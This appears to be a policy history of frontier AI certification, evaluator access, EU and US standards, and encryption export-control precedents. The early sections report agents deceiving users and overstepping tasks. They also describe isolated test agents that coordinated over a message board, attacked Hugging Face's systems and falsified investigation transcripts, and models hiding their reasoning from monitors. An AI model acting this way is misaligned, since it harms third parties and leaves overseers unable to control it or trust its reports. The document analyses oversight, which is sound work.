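Developers can also monitor models in use, often by having one AI review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. METR's 2025 check on GPT-5 relied partly on reading its reasoning, so the same check could reveal less about a newer model.

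Agents sometimes act against their users' wishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception. The list includes only known incidents, so it can't show how often such behaviour happens.

Benchmarks can measure how often a model misbehaves in a fixed set of scenarios, but a low rate is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is also hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

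### The breach at OpenAI in July 2026

A model can cause harm before anyone certifies or exports it. OpenAI was still testing the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The tests involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a model for internal use only. The agents set up a shared message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July.

OpenAI later let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relied on those transcripts alone could have been misled.

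The danger came from how OpenAI ran its own tests. A product certificate would not have covered it, because a certificate describes the model that customers get, with its safeguards on. An export licence would not have covered it either, because OpenAI had not transferred anything to a foreign customer. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

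Audits of the whole company could examine such tests. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The July breach happened anyway, so an occasional audit is no substitute for a developer's own security.

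### What evaluators need and rarely get

To audit a company closely, evaluators need its internal records, its unreleased models and enough time. They usually get much less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, plus Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

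The investigators at OpenAI had better access, with six days on site and over a thousand full transcripts. But they had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In October, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

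In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Keeping evaluation evidence confidential makes it harder to govern AI as trusted infrastructure. The evidence that would let a German regulator check the evaluators' reasoning might also help a rival laboratory, so a developer can cite security as well as commercial reasons for withholding it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Without that evidence, the regulator has to trust METR's judgement.

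Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR does criticise Anthropic. For example, it found that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also stands by its conclusions about the OpenAI breach, but admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because evaluators would no longer need an invitation.

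Evaluators with deep access also become targets for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. If a foreign attacker reached unreleased models through an evaluator in the future, the evaluator's access would have provided a way around export controls.

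### Certifying without proof of perfection

Supporters of certification can reply that no industry waits for a perfect product. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, rates some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled attacker with specified tools. A safe with a 30-minute rating can still be opened, but a bank uses the rating to decide what to keep inside and how quickly its guards must arrive, and its insurer uses it to set a premium.

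A certifier could rate a hosted model's safeguards similarly, for example by reporting that expert testers needed at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak in a named version. The bank in Frankfurt could use that figure to compare suppliers. Unlike a safe manufacturer, the provider could also repair the safeguards for every customer at once.

The comparison with safes also has limits. A jailbreak posted online may work for thousands of people the same day, whereas breaking into one safe doesn't open every other safe of that type. A rating for safeguards would therefore need an expiry date, continuous testing and a duty to report bypasses. It would mean little for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

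The reply is weaker for unobserved behaviour. People who test safes know how burglars work, but Cotra points out that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would resist human control. She also thinks companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence before they try to certify anything. After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators added road tests to their laboratory tests. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in ordinary use, which AISI's findings suggest is becoming harder.

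## Are standards and certification maturing fast enough?

Rating a frontier model's safeguards would require a published standard, and no recognised standards body had written one by early December 2026. A company can earn an accredited certificate for how it manages AI, but not one confirming that a particular frontier model is safe enough to release. The European Commission has delayed the standards that would come closest to this, possibly until 2030. The first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers won't require them until January 2028.

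### What exists in late 2026

| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Can anyone be certified against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 | How an organisation manages AI | Yes, the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published in July 2025 | How certifiers audit against 42001 | No, but accreditors use it to assess certifiers |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation, and systemic risks from the most advanced models | No |
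| EU Code of Practice | Most relevant developers have signed | How to meet those duties | No |
| EN 18286, a European standard | Adopted in July 2026 | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | It helps a maker show compliance, but not for frontier models |
| European standards for general-purpose models | Put off | The duties in the third row | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March 2026 | How to run automated benchmark tests | No |
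| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Voluntary | How member companies test for and manage severe risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | No, but an auditor checks compliance |

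A frontier developer can get an ordinary certificate only for the standard in the first row, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, were due on 28 February 2025 and came out on 7 July (ISO, 2025). One clause bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, according to *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from the Indian accreditor NABCB. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that in November 2025 BSI became the first certifier approved for this work by Britain's national accreditation service. That was almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published.

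European law goes further than any certificate. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks such as large-scale cyber attacks and loss of control. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. However, the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

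Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories promise to follow the Code, and the AI Office judges whether they have done so. No accredited body issues a certificate that a bank could show its regulator.

American federal work is mostly guidance on methods. The government has renamed CAISI as CAISSI, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents as support for industry-led standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also publishes guidance on testing. Its members are unusually well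 placed to know which methods work, but they are writing guidance for themselves.

The states have written the binding rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will run their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The penalties are modest. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), whereas a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million.

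### Why the European standards are late

The AI Act depends on harmonised standards, which translate its broad duties into engineering requirements. A company that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023 to write the standards, and expected them by August 2025.

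On Substack, adamleonsmith explains why the committee missed its deadline. It was one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work, and it had to reach consensus. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established good practice. Standards for simpler products are often delayed too. The revision of the European cement standard, for example, has taken over a decade.

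In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time but reduces scrutiny, which is important because the drafters make political choices as well as technical ones. The Ombudsman points out that they have to decide how much safety and protection of fundamental rights is appropriate.

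The first standard, EN 18286, was ready on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, policing or sorting emergency patients in a hospital, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". A frontier model inside such a system comes under the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which EN 18286 does not address. The companion standard on risk management went out for consultation only in May 2026, according to the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

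Lawmakers therefore changed the law's timetable to fit the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the standards' "delayed preparation" as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

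Frontier developers face a longer wait. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code of Practice before requesting standards for general-purpose models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. This order is reasonable, since a standard that fixed the testing methods of 2025 would already be out of date. But until the standards exist, developers have no settled European requirement to be certified against.

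### A sound process and a safe model

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so an auditor checks, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and reviews them. Two developers could both pass even if one's model would help an attacker far more than the other's. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditors, describes the standard as "intentionally general" and recommends adding testable criteria in riskier settings. Certifiers already do this for food safety and timber, but nobody has done it for frontier models.

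The Code of Practice is closer to the subject, but much of it also concerns how a company organises itself. One commitment requires a developer to divide responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The wording was unclear enough that, over a year after the duties began, the European Commission published a legal analysis and a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

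Illinois comes closest to an outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement that companies hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. However, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits test companies against their own standards.

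Suppose one developer promises to release a model only if expert testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while another sets its threshold at 10 hours. The testers need 90 hours for the first developer's model and 12 for the second's. If both developers release their models, only the first has broken its promise, although its safeguards lasted more than seven times as long. An audit would be useful because it would reveal the broken promise, but it would also give developers a reason to promise less, unless the state or their customers set a minimum.

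Even the European duties rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November open letter in which civil society groups and researchers make this complaint. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

### How the clocks compare

| Task | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard | EN 18286, from the Commission's request to adoption | Nearly 38 months |
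| Writing rules for its auditors | From ISO/IEC 42001 to 42006 | About 19 months |
| Starting compulsory audits | Illinois, from signature to the first duty | Nearly 18 months |
| Auditing one system at the first assurance level | Estimate by Brundage and colleagues | A few weeks to a few months |
| Evaluating one model | METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days |
| Releasing the next model | OpenAI and Anthropic, second half of 2026 | Under three months |

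The last figure comes from models covered elsewhere in this history. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, then GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and then versions 5.1 and 5.2. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after Kimi K3.

Nobody has to write a new standard for every model, so the gap between 38 months and three is less serious than it looks. A requirement that expert testers need some minimum time to find a universal jailbreak could stay the same for years. The tests and the threshold, such as 40 hours, would need revising much more often, so a sensible standard would keep them in a separate document that a smaller group could update. The delay that recurs with each model is more serious.

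### Nine months to certify, three months to the next model

If certification takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every three, a model released in January is certified in October, when its third successor comes out. A bank that buys only certified models is then three releases behind, and it stays three behind as long as auditors can work on three models at once.

With only one audit team, the gap grows. The team finishes auditing A in October, then starts on D and certifies it the following July. Until then the bank has to keep using A, while other customers have moved on to F.

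Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in about half a year, so by the time A has its certificate, anyone can probably download a model that is about as capable. If the developer had held A back until certification, attackers might have had an equivalent before the bank's defenders did.

Several remedies become possible if six of the nine months go on the company, for example on its security, records and staff interviews, and three go on testing the model.

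| Approach | Wait after release | Releases behind when approval arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every version | 9 months | 3 | The model is out of date |
| Certify the developer only | None | 0 | Nobody outside has tested this version |
| Reuse the findings on the company and test the model | 3 months | 1 | The company may have changed |
| Do the same, with automated tests that take a month | 1 month | 0 | Some dangers are hard to automate tests for |
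| Approve provisionally and finish the audit later | None | 0 | Customers rely on the model before the evidence is complete |

Certifying the developer is the quickest remedy, and it covers some dangers that product tests miss, such as the careless internal testing behind OpenAI's July breach. But a certificate for a management system normally lasts three years, with an annual audit, and the developer in this example would release 12 models in that time. Certification would not have prevented the June dispute either, because a company with excellent procedures can still release a model whose safeguards outsiders get past within days.

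Testing only what has changed works well when the change is isolated. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier on the same underlying model, so a certifier could have concentrated on the classifier. But further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer wasn't trying to change. A new release can also bring a large jump in ability, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's network test.

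The Code of Practice already contains a version of this remedy. Developers can skip an independent external evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This is reasonable for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison first and has an obvious interest in finding that the new model qualifies.

Automated tests are fast and can be cheap. AISI's network test typically took GPT-6.2 Astra less than a day, so repeating it on another model would hardly delay a release. Building such a test takes months, though, and a test that a model passes every time can't show how much better its successor is. If each generation of tests lasts for only a release or two, evaluators need to develop several new ones at once. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also describes consistent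 practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

Standards bodies have already used provisional approval. According to the IAF, Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier for AI management systems against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then moved it to the final text. For models, the method works only if approval can be withdrawn effectively, so it suits only hosted ones. If the full audit takes nine months, it would also outlast the model's time as the developer's best, and customers would only ever have used the model under provisional approval.

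For most hosted models, combining a yearly audit of the developer with a month of testing for each new version looks workable. Customers could use the new version provisionally for low-risk work during that month. A sharp rise in a dangerous ability would trigger a longer examination and stop any wider release. In the example, the bank would get its certificate two months before the next model came out. That certificate would offer roughly the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, which may be enough for a bank's customer service but not for giving foreigners a model with Mythos 5's hacking abilities. For open-weight models, testers would have to finish before release.

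### Who would do the testing?

Five frontier developers, each releasing four models a year, would produce 20 models a year. If every model needed a nine-month audit, auditors would have 15 audits under way at any time. Auditing each developer once a year would require only five audits a year. The choice between auditing models and auditing developers therefore affects how many specialists are needed as well as how long customers wait.

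Governments have few full-time testers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people enforce the European rules on frontier models. Even if they all worked only on audits, there would be fewer than three people for each of the 15 audits. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, but it can't replace full-time testers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Such requests let a small office cover many companies, but the information still comes from the developers themselves.

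The outlook for US government testing had worsened by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called CAISI "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The end of publication may harm certification more than the leadership vacancy. Private testers and foreign governments could have reused CAISI's methods, and customers could have compared its results with a developer's claims.

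Private evaluators could fill some of the gap. Their funding comes mainly from a small group of philanthropists and from the companies they evaluate, which Nguyen considers a threat to their independence. Nguyen wants the large accounting firms to enter the field. They have the staff and auditing experience, but they would have to hire or train people who can test whether a model will help write an exploit. ISO/IEC 42006 also bans certifiers from advising their clients, so the firms would have to choose between consulting and certification for each customer. That would make their certificates more credible but leave each developer with fewer certifiers to choose from.

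Even a well-staffed evaluator needs access to the model. RUSI points out that the Code of Practice requires "appropriate access" for external evaluators without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The Code also excuses a developer from external evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from stopping a release, but it can leave a model without an outside check.

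AI tools may ease the shortage by reading transcripts and running tests. They were often unreliable when investigators used them at OpenAI, so a person still had to check the important findings. They can also draft a standard in an afternoon, but Europe's delay was mainly due to the committee having to agree on what the standard should require.

### Did the June shock speed things up?

Most of the visible progress since June 2026 had begun earlier. CEN and CENELEC took their emergency measures eight months before the order to Anthropic. The Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's, which both predate the order. The AI Office got its powers on a date European lawmakers set in 2024.

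The order prompted quick promises from Anthropic, and by December six companies had pledged to hire external auditors. These promises could form the basis of a standard, particularly if the auditors use common methods and publish enough for others to copy them. But the jailbreak severity scale is still unfinished, and the White House's testing framework is unpublished.

Supporters of trusted infrastructure can read this as the start of a familiar process in which a crisis persuades companies to accept rules they had resisted. Nguyen notes that American airlines once opposed reporting requirements and later benefited from their reputation for safety. A June order that disrupted every customer's work gives developers a strong commercial reason to want a published test they can pass, and gives customers a reason to ask for one.

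A less hopeful reading is that emergencies come faster than institutions can prepare, so governments use the powers they already have. Froman expects "ad hoc legal contortions" through export controls and similar measures until Congress passes a framework. Nguyen, who hopes for the first outcome, also fears that a large failure would produce rushed and incompatible laws. Officials who can already restrict a model quickly may feel less need to help build a slower approval process.

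The record since June fits the less hopeful reading better. Commerce got two models taken offline in an afternoon, and the next six months of work produced commitments but no finished standard for frontier models. Companies' new auditors could change that in 2027 if their reports turn out to be more than private advice. If another emergency comes first, the EU will be able to order a model off its market, but no American state will yet require an audit. Nor will a developer have a recognised certificate it could use to persuade Commerce not to send a second letter.

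## What happened with encryption and hacking tools

Until 1996, American export law treated most commercial encryption software as a weapon. Today nearly every phone contains strong encryption, and companies can sell most of it abroad without applying for a licence. Supporters of trusted infrastructure want frontier AI to follow a similar path. Their opponents can point to hacking tools, which governments agreed in 2013 to start controlling.

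### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the method has no weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

After the Second World War, most buyers of encryption were governments, and the State Department controlled it as a munition. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) explain why this was much harsher than the dual-use rules. A seller needed a separate licence for each customer, and getting one could take months. Companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who their customers were. Officials could also refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get an equally good product elsewhere. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest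 in exporting encryption.

The NSA wanted encryption to be rare as well as weak. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to sort each message as worth recording or not, and even weak encryption, if widely used, would have interfered with that sorting.

Export controls helped keep encryption rare inside the United States too. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and many couldn't afford to build two versions of a product, so they sold the version with weak encryption everywhere. Larger companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions with weaker encryption or none, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history favouring strong encryption from the think tank New America.

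A legal limit based on computing power can become outdated quickly. In 1992, the government agreed to quickly approve encryption exports with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in roughly a month. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a $250,000 machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

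### PGP, Clipper and the Bernstein case

The programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies reached foreign users even though people had uploaded it only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't object. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting a cryptography textbook in 1994, the State Department allowed the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

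In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Each chip had an 80-bit key, and the government would keep a copy. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption while shutting the government out.

Officials then offered to let software companies export stronger products if an approved third party kept copies of the keys, an idea the European Commission rejected in 1997. The offer resembles the proposal to combine licences with assurance, but its condition made the product less secure for the customer. A hospital has much more reason to accept a requirement to protect its own accounts.

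The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. His encryption program, Snuffle, took up fewer than four printed pages. He built it around a hash function, a mathematical routine that the export rules did not control, partly to show that the rules' distinction between hash functions and encryption was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, his academic paper about it. He sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected his right to publish.

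A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) compares source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. A rule that makes people get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely accept. This rule let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, or delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and the applicant had no right to go to court. The government replied that it was controlling what the code could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that it doesn't lose its protection just because computers can use it too.

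In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government issued new export rules and persuaded the court that the case was moot. Legion's lawsuit over the June 2026 order could end the same way.

### How the controls loosened

In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) acknowledged in a memorandum that encryption had widespread legitimate uses and mattered to the economy. But Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) gave the Justice Department a vote on licences and let officials ignore whether foreign companies sold comparable products. Diffie and Landau note that the State Department's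 licensing staff moved to Commerce too, which made the change look superficial.

For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys. The administration dropped that condition in September 1998. A year later, it announced that export rules would largely stop depending on key length.

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, put the new policy into effect on 14 January 2000. Its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review. They could ship 30 days after applying for the review unless officials objected. Programmers only had to notify the bureau to publish open-source code. Foreign employees of American computer companies in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on encryption,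 according to the bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The rule still required licences for many sales to foreign governments and kept the restrictions on embargoed countries.

Some controls survive. *Encryption items*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in the February 2025 version of the EAR, still requires a licence in principle for every destination except Canada, but published exceptions cover most products. Public source code is outside the regulations, though programmers must notify BIS if it uses non-standard cryptography. BIS's *License Exception ENC* requires companies to have network infrastructure products and encryption customised for governments classified by BIS before they can use the main exception. The government therefore gave up control over sales to ordinary customers but kept a closer watch on the products that carry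 the communications of most interest to intelligence agencies.

### Why did the government give in?

Foreign competition made the controls harder to defend. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found the products about as good as American ones. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that when earlier studies found hundreds of such products, officials switched to arguing that the products were no good. The government had known about these products for years before it changed the rules, so foreign competition alone can't explain the timing.

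Commercial pressure better explains why the administration loosened the controls. In a 1998 study, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that they would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Though only a rough forecast, this gave Congress a reason to act. A bill to free most encryption exports gained 258 sponsors in the House, a majority but 32 short of the number needed to override a veto. It had passed five committees and was heading for a House vote when the administration announced similar changes. By acting first, the administration kept the power to write the rules. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

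The Bernstein case probably influenced the new rules on source code more than the other new rules. The appeals court had ruled on source code only four months before the announcement, and the new rules freed open-source code almost completely. But the court had expressly declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the form in which companies sold most of their software.

Online trade gave many more people a reason to want encryption, and Diffie and Landau call the internet the most conspicuous cause of the change. Kehl and colleagues argue that the resulting freedom helped the internet economy grow. Bernstein points out on his cr.yp.to blog (2024) that online trade was already booming by 1999. This weakens the claim that trade depended on liberalisation, but a booming industry could still have pushed the government to liberalise. The 1998 changes had already made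 exceptions for uses such as electronic banking, so the most urgent commercial needs were partly met before the controls ended.

The government's own interests were changing too. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which wouldn't be secure enough if export rules discouraged companies from adding strong encryption. Expert advice seems to have mattered less. In 1996, a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended looser controls and found that the public could debate the policy without classified information. But the administration kept most of the controls for three more years.

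### Standards came first, but did not open the border

| Year | Export rules | Standards and certification |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Encryption is a munition | The government adopts the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) |
| 1994–95 | 40-bit products get quick approval | FIPS 140-1 sets requirements for encryption products, and official validation begins |
| 1996 | Commerce takes over most licensing | The first version of the Common Criteria appears |
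| 1997 | 56-bit exports require a promise on key recovery | The competition for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) opens |
| 1998 | The government drops that promise | Five countries agree to recognise Common Criteria certificates |
| 2000 | Most controls end in January | More countries join in May, and a winner emerges from the AES competition in October |
| 2001 | Further easing follows in 2002 | AES becomes a federal standard, and FIPS 140-2 replaces 140-1 |

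FIPS 140 covers the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited private laboratory tests a specific version, and the American and Canadian governments issue a certificate at one of four levels. American federal agencies must generally buy validated products to protect sensitive information, so manufacturers have a strong reason to pay for the tests.

The Common Criteria cover a wider range of security products. The maker or a group of buyers writes down what a product should protect against, and a laboratory checks the product at one of seven levels of depth. Under the original arrangement, members accepted one another's certificates for the lowest four levels. In 2014, they generally limited this to the lowest two, unless the product met a jointly agreed set of requirements. After 16 years of mutual recognition, members were still wary of relying on one another's deeper evaluations.

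AES came from an unusually open process. Researchers from many countries submitted 15 methods, and outsiders spent about two years trying to break them. Two Belgians designed the winner, Rijndael, so the United States chose a foreign design for its own government while it was still loosening controls on American encryption.

Certification clearly didn't cause the liberalisation on its own. The American government approved DES for its own offices in 1977 but restricted its export for two more decades. Certifying a product as secure could even give the NSA more reason to keep it from foreigners. Standards probably helped indirectly by giving the government a way to buy strong commercial products, which it then wanted companies to make. After 2000, certificates mainly helped customers judge quality.

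Security evaluations sometimes missed flaws. In 2017, researchers found that some security chips from the German company Infineon generated RSA keys that attackers could work out, even though products containing the flawed code had passed both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria evaluations.

### The cost of weak export versions

Export-grade encryption caused trouble long after companies stopped needing it. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. Many servers still accepted the weak methods that companies had added in the 1990s to meet the export rules.

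In March 2015, researchers described an attack called FREAK. Someone controlling the connection, for example through a café's wireless network, could change the browser's opening request so that the server offered a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys are a different kind from the 40-bit ones and must be much longer to be secure. Some browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then break the key in hours and steal passwords. The flaw affected traffic between Apple or Android devices and a very large number of websites. Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, which used a weakness in the connection protocol itself to force a similar downgrade.

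Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export versions. The browser bugs and years of neglected maintenance also contributed to FREAK, but without the export rules there would have been no export-grade keys to exploit. The flaws put Americans at risk too, 15 years after the government had abandoned the policy.

The provider of a hosted AI model could retire a weaker export version everywhere at once, so it probably wouldn't linger for 15 years. But if the two versions shared an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, a jailbreak could expose the stronger one.

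### The control on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It replaced a Cold War body that had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. In December 2013, its members added "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to steal data or take control, to those controls. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that the members' targets included the spyware that companies sell to governments.

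The control covered the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The technology category caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing code that exploits it, then sends the code to the program's maker. If the maker is abroad, the researcher may have exported controlled technology.

The European Union adopted the control in October 2014, according to the Export Law Blog (2015). The U.S. Department of Commerce published a draft rule the following May. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada and allowed few exceptions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. EFF said it was "quite troubled" by the draft and urged others to object. Companies with security teams in several countries worried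 they would need licences to discuss an attack with their own staff. Privacy International, which wanted controls on spyware, also thought the draft did not clearly protect research.

The United States withdrew the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members. In 2017, they agreed to exempt the technology that people exchange when they report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS published a narrower rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, 2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

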